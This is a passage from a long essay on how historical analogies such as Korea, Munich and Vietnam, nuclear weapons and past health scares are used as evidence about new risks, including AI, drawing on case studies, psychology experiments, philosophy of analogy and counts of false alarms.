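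Johnson's advisers could have filled in the first part like this in the spring of 1965:

- **Known:** South Vietnam's army was losing ground, its governments kept changing, and North Vietnam was sending men and supplies to the insurgents.
- **Unclear:** Nobody could say how far the insurgency depended on the North, or what would bring China into the war.
- **Presumed:** North Vietnam would give way once the pressure hurt enough, and neighbouring countries would be in danger if the South fell.

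The similarities between Korea and Vietnam are easier to list than the differences. Both countries had a communist government in the North, supported by China and the Soviet Union, and an American ally in the South. But in Korea, a conventional army crossed a recognised line in strength in June 1950, and the United Nations called on its members to help repel it. In South Vietnam, many of the fighters were southerners who lived among the population they were trying to win over. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) draws a similar contrast, arguing that the major communist powers directed the Korean conflict while the Vietnamese conflict had local roots.

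This difference is important because South Korea survived by means that were not available in South Vietnam. In Korea, American and allied troops pushed an invading army back and then held a front across the peninsula, but in South Vietnam they had no such front to hold. The Korean comparison therefore failed as a prediction that intervention would work, which was what its supporters most needed from it, though it remained a reasonable warning about China. To see this, officials had to ask what had produced the result in Korea and whether the same cause was present in Vietnam, because counting similarities and differences would not have been enough.

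People can also follow the routine and still lose the argument. Ball drew up a list of this kind in a memorandum of October 1964. He noted that South Vietnam had no United Nations mandate behind it, had a far less stable government than South Korea's, and faced gradual infiltration instead of an open invasion. His colleagues read it and were not persuaded. Neustadt and May suggest a further question that may help with people who have made up their minds: what new facts would change your presumption? They named it after Russell Alexander, a doctor who had asked something similar during planning for the 1976 swine flu programme. An official who cannot name any such facts is unlikely to change course because of a list.

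### Munich against Vietnam

After the American defeat in Vietnam, people began to use that war as an analogy too, usually to support the opposite of what they had learned from Munich. In *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, a study for the US Air War College, Record (1998) says that American decision-makers took Munich to mean that they should use force early against totalitarian aggressors, and Vietnam to mean that they should keep out of other people's civil wars, especially long ones in places of little strategic importance. He calls both analogies "syndromes" because officials came to think they must avoid a repeat of either one "on any scale" and "at any cost".

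Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, turned the second lesson into six tests in a 1984 speech. Before using force, he said, the United States should have a vital interest at stake, intend to win, set clear objectives, match its forces to them, be reasonably sure of support from Congress and the public, and have exhausted the alternatives. Record observes that only the Second World War has met all six. He also reports an objection to the final test, that Britain and France treated force against Hitler as a last resort and so had to fight on much worse terms. A leader who follows Weinberger's tests will therefore avoid another Vietnam but be slow to recognise another Hitler.

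A leader can therefore settle much of the argument by choosing which event to mention. But even people who agree on the event may disagree about its lesson. Americans, for example, disagree about why they lost in Vietnam. Record describes one school that blames misjudgements about the war and a South Vietnamese state that could not have survived. Another holds that victory was within reach until civilian interference, the anti-war movement and a hostile press prevented it.

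These explanations led to opposite policies in 2009, when the Obama administration was debating whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. According to Brands and Suri in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*, sceptics in the White House read Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, about the folly of step-by-step escalation in the 1960s. Officials in the Pentagon preferred Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which argues that the army had found an effective strategy by the late 1960s and that political will at home then collapsed. Both groups drew their analogy from Vietnam, and both had read about the war. They disagreed about what would have happened if the United States had persisted, which no document can settle.

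Mumford argues that the use of analogies has become more ideological since the attacks of September 2001. Supporters of George W. Bush's foreign policy cast Saddam Hussein as Hitler, and opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq called it another Vietnam. He thinks both sides mainly wanted to justify positions they already held. He supports his claim of a change over time with examples but no count, and he acknowledges that Eden used analogies in the same way in the 1950s.

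Drawing on the journalist Bob Woodward's account, Mumford also reports that on the day after the September 2001 attacks Bush was frustrated because everyone was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991. Bush had Vietnam in mind and wanted to prepare Americans for a long conflict. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, took from Vietnam the lesson that pauses in bombing looked weak, while Colin Powell, the secretary of state, feared another war without a coherent plan. They had these thoughts while planning the war, so the need to justify it to the public is unlikely to explain all of them.

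### What experimenters have found

Historians cannot rerun a crisis without the analogy to see whether leaders would have acted differently, but psychologists can run a similar test on volunteers by randomly assigning them to read the same story with or without a reference to the past.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran the best-known early experiments. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Gilovich then gave 42 political science students a made-up international crisis. Some versions contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees travelling in boxcars and a briefing in a room named after Churchill. Others had refugees in small boats and a room named after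 Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War versions recommended more forceful responses.

This happened even when the students did not think the crisis resembled the Second World War. That is a problem for anyone who relies on Neustadt and May's lists, because people can hardly list the differences from a case they do not know they are using. But the samples were tiny. A study with 42 participants can detect only a large effect, and it measures its size poorly.

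Larger studies have found smaller effects. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,282 people, most of them in Belgium, France and Britain. In the first two, participants read either that the harsh Treaty of Versailles had helped to cause the Second World War or that concessions at Munich had. They then read an article, supposedly for a separate study, that described the American approach to nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the lesson they had read to Iran, the Munich group should have expected worse results from a conciliatory approach, and the Versailles group should have expected worse results from an uncompromising one.

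The four experiments gave different results, and their combined average effect of 0.08 standard deviations could not be distinguished from zero. The effect was 0.24 among people whose knowledge of the present situation was one standard deviation below average, and close to zero among the better informed. This offers some reassurance about experts but not about senior officials, because the samples contained few people with that kind of knowledge, and Ghilani and colleagues note that well-informed policymakers do rely on analogies.

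While those experiments concerned predictions, Blair and colleagues studied persuasion. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026) reports their three experiments, conducted with 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response to it. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes strong military action. Some participants also read the president's argument that Munich showed the danger of giving in. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban missile crisis, and mass killings in Myanmar with the Bosnian war. Within each scenario, the president's policy was the same for all participants.

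On average, adding an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. Two analogies, both used in a scenario about Iran, had no clear effect. The president cited either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he would not try to overthrow the government. Both wars were reasons to reject regime change, but not reasons to choose the limited strike he had ordered. Blair and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is why the comparisons failed to persuade.

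The analogies raised positive views of the president's personal qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, but raised expectations that his policy would succeed by only 7.8. Some participants may therefore have trusted the policy because the president seemed to know some history. The final experiment, with 1,469 people, compared the Munich analogy with two other justifications for action over Taiwan, the president's gut feeling and the advice of government experts. The analogy worked better than gut feeling, though the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.034). It did not work detectably better or worse than expert advice.

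The political scientist Anil Menon and three colleagues tested analogies that a leader had actually used. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave speeches to foreign audiences that referred to their own history. The Conversation's *Your past is my present* describes him as appealing to pride in Britain, guilt in Germany and trauma in the United States and Israel. For *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), Menon and his colleagues ran simultaneous survey experiments in all four countries. The speech excerpts shown in Britain mentioned the Second World War, those in the United States mentioned Pearl Harbor and the 2001 attacks, and those in Germany and Israel mentioned the Holocaust.

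The excerpts produced the expected emotions in every country. Support for aiding Ukraine rose only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little. Menon and his colleagues conclude that historical analogies have limited power to persuade.

Both teams found that people respond to analogies, and neither found that analogies have any special power over opinion. Blair and colleagues found that an analogy changed what Americans thought about policy, while Menon and his colleagues found no increase in American support for Ukraine. The results are compatible, because the experiments differed. Blair's participants judged a fictional president of their own country in a crisis they had never heard of, while Menon's heard from a foreign leader about a real war on which many already had an opinion. The teams also asked different questions, and a person can admire a leader's choice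 of strategy without wanting to spend more on it.

Familiarity with the subject plausibly explains much of the gap, because Ghilani and colleagues also found the largest effects among people who knew least about the target case. If that is right, analogies should influence opinion most when a danger is new and few people know much about it. They may also work better when nobody points them out. In experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Shulman and colleagues (2025) found that an explicit comparison at the start was ineffective, and that having participants read about a past conflict and its peace process worked better.

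### Replies to the critics

Defenders of historical reasoning reply that leaders have no real alternative to it. A new crisis has no data of its own, so an official who refuses to compare it with anything must fall back on a general rule. But a rule such as "aggressors always want more" also comes from past cases, without showing which ones. Jervis himself called analogies a "shortcut to rationality". This limited defense is convincing, and few of the critics would reject it. May spent years teaching officials to compare cases better, which suggests he did not want them to stop.

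A more serious reply to the critics is that an analogy may not be the reason a leader chose a policy. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says that political actors also "reason in reverse", citing lessons to sell policies they support for other reasons. Brands and Suri say this appears to happen about as often as real attempts to learn from history. Record suspects something similar of Vietnam, arguing that Johnson escalated at least partly because he feared that abandoning South Vietnam would bring a political backlash and destroy his presidency. A better analogy would not have removed that fear.

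Khong answers that officials used analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that the comparison with Korea helps to explain which kind of intervention they chose. This is good evidence that analogies are not only for show, but it is not conclusive, because officials also argue to win in private meetings, and Ball and Bundy were both trying to persuade Johnson. Domestic politics could also explain some of the restraint, since a gradual war was easier to combine with Johnson's plans for reform at home. Analogies and political fear probably both influenced the decisions of 1965, but the documents do not show how much each mattered.

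The experiments make this dispute more puzzling, because if expert advice persuades the public as well as an analogy does, leaders who only want to persuade have no special reason to choose analogies. Blair and colleagues suggest that leaders may use analogies because they find them helpful in making up their own minds, as Khong believes, or because they overestimate how well analogies persuade other people.

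Critics of analogies have mostly studied disasters, just as students of intelligence have mostly studied underreaction. Suez and Vietnam became famous because they went badly, and scholars then found bad analogies in the records. They might have found just as many analogies behind successful decisions if they had searched those records as carefully. Truman cited the 1930s when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and South Korea survived. American Diplomacy defends his government's view that the major communist powers were behind the invasion. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John and Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the president chose a naval blockade instead. A study of the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 in Brands and Suri's book concludes that the Munich and Vietnam analogies had both good and bad effects on American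 policy.

Scholars also examine a narrow range of analogies. *Historical analogies, traumatic past and responses to the war in Ukraine* (Kalhousová, Finkel and Kocián, 2024) found that German, Polish and Czech leaders drew on a wide variety of past events when responding to the Russian invasion, while scholars keep returning to a few, such as Munich and Vietnam. The case studies show convincingly how an analogy can mislead a government, but not how often this happens, because scholars did not choose them as a fair sample of the decisions in which leaders used analogies.

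## When does a past case count as evidence about a new risk?

The Korean War was a sound warning to Johnson's officials about China but a poor guide to what intervention in Vietnam would achieve. The value of a comparison therefore depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling good inferences from analogy from bad ones. Probability theory can also help estimate how much one case should change someone's mind, which is usually less than people expect.

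### Features that produced the outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample to a rule often found in logic textbooks, that an analogy is stronger the more ways in which two cases are alike. Two swans can have the same colour and two lines can have the same length, and these relations have the same logical properties (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of equal length do too, because the shared properties have nothing to do with gathering.

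In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test than counting likenesses. She listed the features of the source case and the target case in two columns, with matching features side by side. She then asked whether the shared features had caused the outcome in the source case. She rejected an analogy if the target case clearly lacked one of the essential features or causes.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, set out two similar conditions in 2010. The source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be no critical difference that prevents this connection from holding in the target case. Which differences are critical depends on the argument. The lack of a front to hold in South Vietnam was critical to any forecast that intervention would succeed, but irrelevant to the warning about China.

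Bartha's conditions also show what is missing from Reason's use of the 1889 cartoon. Electric wires killed people in public, in ways a coroner could trace, and the city could remove the danger by burying them. If that is why electricity turned out well, the comparison supports optimism about AI harms that are equally visible and easy to correct, but gives little reason for optimism about harms that would stay hidden or be too large to correct afterwards.

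An argument from analogy can even weaken when the two cases have more in common. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the warmer Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders it. Similarly, if a past disaster happened despite a strong regulator, learning that a new technology also has a strong regulator makes the cases more alike but a second disaster less likely.

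Hesse may be too strict in insisting on causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its power to melt metals. He knew that metal points attracted electricity and guessed that they would also attract lightning. Nobody could explain how the twelve properties were causally connected to this attraction, but his argument was reasonable and his guess was right. Franklin ended the argument by calling for an experiment. People who argue about catastrophes can seldom run one, so they need a causal account more than he did.

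John Norton doubts that any general test will work. According to Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Norton wants philosophers to stop looking for a universal formula and look instead for the local fact behind each analogy. For example, when Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and inferred mountains, he relied on the fact that sunlight and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Norton's account describes Galileo's argument well, but one objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it offers little help when people do not know the underlying fact. People facing a new risk often don't know it, and that is when they most need a past case, since someone who fully understood the mechanism could reason from it directly.

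### The cases people remember

People have to recall a past case before they can test it, and they tend to recall cases by surface similarity. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 students short stories to read. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. She offers him some of her own feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

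About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any earlier ones that came to mind. Some of the new stories resembled the old ones on the surface but had a different plot. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for his promise not to attack, and he shoots her with a bolt fitted with them. Other stories kept the plot and changed everything else. In one, a small country survives an attack by badly aimed missiles, offers to sell its neighbour some of its computers, and receives a promise of peace.

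Surface matches reminded students of the original story 78% of the time, and plot matches did so 44% of the time. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, how well someone could draw conclusions about one story from the other. They gave the plot matches an average of 4.40 and the surface matches 2.80, so they considered the cases they had recalled most easily to be poor guides.

Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary recall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that addressed this objection by using popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a new situation. The film was used by 70% of them when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched.

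Surface likeness is still somewhat useful, because things that look alike often work alike. People also get better at recalling cases by structure as they gain expertise, and prompting helps them use the cases they remember. In experiments from the early 1980s, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% normally solved the problem, and about 30% did so after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, about 75% solved it. Most people had remembered the story but had not thought to use it.

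### How much a chosen case should change an estimate

People remember an unrepresentative sample of the past, and advocates then choose from it the cases that suit them. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose that 70 of 100 past warnings about new chemicals were false alarms. A listener doesn't know the number of false alarms but thinks it is equally likely to be 70 or 30. If she hears a new warning and knows nothing else about it, she should give it a 50% chance of being a false alarm.

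Someone now draws one old warning from the list at random, and it turns out to have been a false alarm. The chance of this was 70% if the list contains 70 false alarms and 30% if it contains 30. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is about 2.3. The listener uses it to revise her odds:

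odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

After this single random case, her odds on the higher figure go from even to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. Her estimate of the chance that the new warning is a false alarm rises by eight percentage points, from 50% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A sceptic who knows the whole list can choose the case instead. He wants a false alarm and will find one whether the list contains 70 of them or 30, so his example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her estimate should stay at 50%. If a campaigner replies with a missed danger, such as lead in petrol, her estimate should not change then either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to treating an analogy as a statistical sample, which is that the person presenting it is always partisan.

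A chosen example carries a little weight if the person choosing it knows few cases. Suppose the sceptic had come across only five of the warnings, at random. The probability that he would have at least one false alarm to offer is 99.8% on the higher figure and 84% on the lower, so offering one favours the higher figure by about 1.2 to 1. If he could not think of any, that would favour the lower figure by about 85 to 1. The listener should therefore ask how many cases he considered and how the others turned out.

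A past case chosen by a sceptic is more useful when it shares a cause with the new case, because the listener can then examine a fact about the new case that the sceptic did not choose. Suppose the listener now learns that 70 of the 100 warnings were false alarms, so that a new warning has a 30% chance of being true. She also learns that in 56 of those 70, tests at the time had produced the harm only at doses far above those people would encounter. The same was true of only 6 of the 30 real harms. Tests on the new chemical show the same pattern. Since the pattern appears in 80% of false alarms and 20% of real harms, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds of a false alarm rise from 70:30 to 280:30, and the chance that the warning is true falls from 30% to about 10%.

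A shared feature unconnected with the outcome would not change the chance of harm. If newspapers had mocked half of the false alarms and half of the true warnings, learning that they were mocking the new warning would leave the chance of harm at 30%.

An advocate can also pick and choose among features. Suppose five independent features are each present in 80% of false alarms and 20% of real harms. A sceptic who checks all five and mentions only one that matches will find a match in nearly all false alarms, but also in 67% of real harms. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5. To prevent this, people should decide which features matter before they look at the target case, or else also report the ones that do not match.

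For most new technologies, nobody has a list of 100 comparable warnings. A single well-understood historical case can partly make up for this by showing how a feature prevented or allowed the harm. That gives some reason to expect the feature to matter again, though analysts must still use judgement to estimate the size of the likelihood ratio.

### Coffee and the chain reaction

In 2024, Scott Alexander attacked the argument that AI will be harmless because people once feared coffee. The argument relies on a hand-picked case and names no cause that coffee and AI share. Alexander usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, which he says always seems to surprise those who make the argument. He also looked for a more sensible argument behind it. Its proponents might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they make the same argument about overpopulation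 and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that prophecies of the end of the world always fail, but the people who feared overpopulation expected many deaths rather than human extinction, and wars and plagues have killed on that scale.

Alexander admits that Russell's story about Rutherford has the same form. An unkind summary would be that something once turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. Alexander considered several defences of both arguments, but none satisfied him.

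A single past case can serve as an existence proof. It shows that confident people have been wrong, so the listener should be less sure. Alexander objects that this refutes only a claim of complete certainty, which few people make. Someone who doubts that he will win the lottery has no reason to change his mind on hearing that somebody once won.

This defence works better for Rutherford than for coffee. People do sometimes treat an eminent scientist's dismissal as settling a question, and one clear exception is enough to show that it does not. Almost nobody believes that every feared novelty does harm, so there is no comparable rule for the coffee story to refute. The Rutherford story also suggests why he was wrong. He judged by the methods he knew, and Szilard thought of another. By contrast, physicists who say that perpetual motion is impossible rely on the conservation of energy, which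 also applies to machines nobody has thought of yet. Russell's example therefore has some force against a sceptic who argues that no present method could produce superintelligence, but much less against one who can name a law that forbids it. It also does not show that superintelligence is likely.

Another defence is that the example reminds listeners of a pattern they already know. The coffee example may bring to mind the scares over marijuana and violent video games, and with them the lesson that people often worry about nothing. But people also worried too little about tobacco and OxyContin, and Alexander points out that the reminder is useful only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He suspects that nobody has established this and that it may be impossible to do so. He adds that demanding such proof would rule out more than 90% of public argument. That is a fair reason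 not to demand it every time, but it does not make the reminder better evidence. The next section looks at attempts to count needless panics and ignored dangers.

The last defence is that nobody meant the example to prove the point alone. Alexander compares the example to the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. An article about tanks can reasonably contribute to a larger case, but a reader who knows that the writer was looking for Russian advantages should learn almost nothing from it, because two roughly equal armies will each be ahead in something. The coffee argument is weaker still, because tanks at least help to win wars, while the safety of coffee has no known connection with the safety of AI.

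Alexander adds that one more case would mean little even if it were chosen fairly, because people already know so much about what has proved dangerous or safe. If someone knows that 70 of 100 warnings were false alarms and then hears of another false alarm, the total becomes 71 of 101, and her estimate rises only from 70% to 70.3%. If she already knew the example, she has no reason to change her estimate at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for treating analogies as evidence. One solution is to use them earlier, to decide whether a new hypothesis deserves serious attention. Russell's story and Friedman's comparison with February 2020 seem better suited to that than to estimating how likely a disaster is.

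### Asking experts for several cases

May's complaint that policymakers settle for the first comparison they think of applies outside foreign policy too. When the United States Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and looked no further. In 1986 the researchers Stewart and Leschine objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Their objection was a good one even before the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there in 1996 and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

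Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell that story to introduce a more disciplined method. They ask experts to describe as many similar situations as they can, list how each resembles and differs from the target case, and rate its similarity from 0 to 10. The experts also say which possible outcome each past case would imply. An administrator then takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, so the experts do not make the final prediction.

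Green and Armstrong tried the new method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company, and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Some experts used the method and others simply gave their judgement. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

| Basis of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
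|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave only one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The published version of the study, Green and Armstrong (2007), repeats the figures for unaided experts, structured analogies and the most successful group.

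Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. Both did worse than chance on the telephone takeover. With only eight conflicts, the overall advantage is modest evidence for the method (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random.

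Experts who thought of one analogy were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who tried the method but thought of none. Experts who thought of two or more did much better, but it is unclear why. The forecast used only the closest case, so the others did not contribute to it directly. Perhaps these experts had more cases to choose a close match from, or simply knew more. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, accuracy fell to about 40%.

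The experts also made poor use of their own analogies. In 22 cases they predicted something different from what their analogies implied, and they were right 25% of the time. They would have been right 45% of the time had they followed the analogies. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, in a related study of unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were less accurate (28%) than low-confidence ones (41%).

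Forecasting the effects of a new technology this way would be harder. Experts on industrial disputes have seen many of them, and each ends in one of a few recognisable ways, whereas a new technology has fewer close precedents and people may not agree on the possible outcomes. So although the study supports writing down several cases and what each implies before making a forecast, it gives no reason to expect 60% accuracy about AI.

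### AI and nuclear weapons

People who write about governing AI often compare it with nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, collects the differences that critics point out:

- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
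- AI is software, which inspectors find much harder to detect than nuclear material.
- Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research.
- AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, so institutions may not keep up.
- Governments disagree about the risks of AI, while the bombing of Hiroshima gave them a shared picture of the nuclear danger.

On Bartha's account, these differences matter more for some proposals than for others. Many writers have suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors need something physical to inspect, so the point about software is a serious objection. It is less serious for proposals to control the advanced chips used to train AI systems, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated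 supply chain. The comparison with uranium still has limits, because chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect, and controls on chips may no longer contain a trained model once someone releases it.

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between the cases overlook why writers often compare them. In the works she reviewed, writers also use nuclear history to supply concepts, to warn against policies that failed, and to widen the range of policies under discussion. She thinks these uses require some similarity between the cases, but much less than copying a nuclear policy would.

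Under mutual assured destruction, each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, which gave both a reason not to attack. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. The idea comes from nuclear history, but whether it would work depends on facts about AI, such as whether a rival could detect the project and disable it in time.

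A warning based on a failed policy needs a closer likeness between the past and present cases than Hatz's account suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and they warn that rivals will distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This warning predicts how governments will behave, so it has to meet Bartha's conditions. It meets them fairly well because the suspected cause of the failure, an unequal bargain between distrustful rivals, could easily recur. The warning is therefore a reasonable one for the agreement that Friedman wants between the United States and China.

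Toby Ord draws another warning from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems and rely on secrecy for the lead they would need to finish it. His analogy depends on rivals wanting the secrets and being able to get them, which people can check without deciding whether AI resembles an atomic bomb.

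A past case needs the least similarity to a new risk when it is used only to widen the range of options. Between 1944 and 1951, people in government seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international monopoly, an idea Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived for AI. One case, even a hand-picked one, is enough to show that governments can discuss such a proposal, but not that they would agree to it. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that there has been only one nuclear age, and the proposals for international control made during it failed.

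## How often have past warnings about technology been wrong?

Scott Alexander suspected that nobody had established whether needless panics outnumber ignored dangers. Several researchers have tried to count, with very different results. A list of 26 environmental alarms contains no true ones, while a study of 88 alleged false alarms concluded that only four were in fact false. People who quote such figures treat them as base rates, meaning the share of comparable past cases (the reference class) that turned out a given way. Neither figure is a good base rate for warnings about technology, because of how the researchers chose their cases and what they counted as a true warning.

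### Health warnings from 1948 to 1971

The sociologist Allan Mazur made the most balanced count of past warnings. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he asks how people can tell early on whether to take a new warning seriously. He took 31 cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless on public controversies over technology, so that the warnings would be old enough for scientific judgement to have matured. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the subjects.

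Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Lawless had assembled the cases decades earlier, so Mazur had less room to pick examples that suited a conclusion.

He also looked for early signs that separated the two groups. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners worked unusually hard to publicise were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage, so heavy publicity is no reason to dismiss a danger.

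Both of Mazur's signs counted against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned that the insecticide DDT was killing wildlife and might cause cancer in people. The signs would have misled people, because DDT did harm birds. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist, outside any research institution. Her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

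Mazur's sample has only 31 cases, so if three of the warnings counted as true turned out to be mistaken, false alarms would be in the majority. The sample includes only public controversies, so it leaves out warnings that officials quietly accepted and warnings that nobody noticed.

### Lists compiled by critics of alarm

In *But Is It True?* (1995), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and his students at Berkeley examined the scientific evidence behind well-known environmental scares, including acid rain, global warming and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. He concluded that most of the claims were false, unproven or greatly exaggerated. Checking the evidence for each claim makes the book more useful than a list of old headlines. But Wildavsky chose prominent controversies instead of drawing a sample, so his verdicts do not yield an error rate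 for warnings in general.

A few years later, the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, published a longer list, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The group was looking for unfounded scares, so its list cannot show how common they are. It also counted a scare as unfounded if people had exaggerated a very small risk or failed to compare a risk with the product's benefits.

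The forecasters Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong attempted a proper count, using the structured analogies method described in the previous section. Their target case was the alarm over climate change. According to Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, they searched the literature, asked experts for similar alarms and received 71 suggestions. They kept 26 that met three conditions:

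- The alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment.
- Experts, politicians and the media had endorsed it.
- People had called for strong action.

Green and Armstrong judged all 26 forecasts wrong. Governments had acted on 23 of the alarms, and *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) says this action did harm in 20 cases and no good in any. Green and Armstrong expected the alarm over climate change to end the same way, but it has not, and 2024 set a new record for global temperature.

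The list appears in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), which Armstrong presented as testimony to a committee of the US Congress. The list includes some famous failures, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass famine, but also leaded petrol and asbestos, which did enormous harm. Armstrong and Green coded the cases themselves, though they called the findings preliminary and invited other experts to check them.

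In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the method but found the results "disturbingly flawed". He checked the two alarms he knew something about. Armstrong and Green rated each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if the feared effect was absent or minor, and −1 if events went in the opposite direction. They gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman thought the right score was 0, because the consensus was that wiring has no effect.

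They also gave −1 to the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Taken literally, this score means that breathing radon prevents lung cancer. Gelman had worked on radon for years and understood that it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A commenter on his post would have scored the forecast +1. Another noticed that none of the 26 alarms had received that score, which is a reason to suspect the selection or the scoring.

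Green defended a similar verdict in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. He argued that campaigners had taken the known effects of high doses of mercury and assumed that the small amounts in fish would also do harm. This is a reasonable objection to their method, but it does not settle whether their forecast was wrong, because a weak method can still produce a true conclusion.

The list has problems besides its scoring. Listeria in cheese and salmonella in eggs hardly fit the condition that an alarm should forecast a catastrophe from human effects on the environment. Three entries, from 1798, 1968 and 1972, express the same fear that population growth will bring famine. If they failed for the same reason, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

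### Checking the critics' examples

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected cases that others had described as needless regulation and checked whether that description was right. They found 88 cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most came from a few sources, including Mazur, Wildavsky and the American Council on Science and Health's review.

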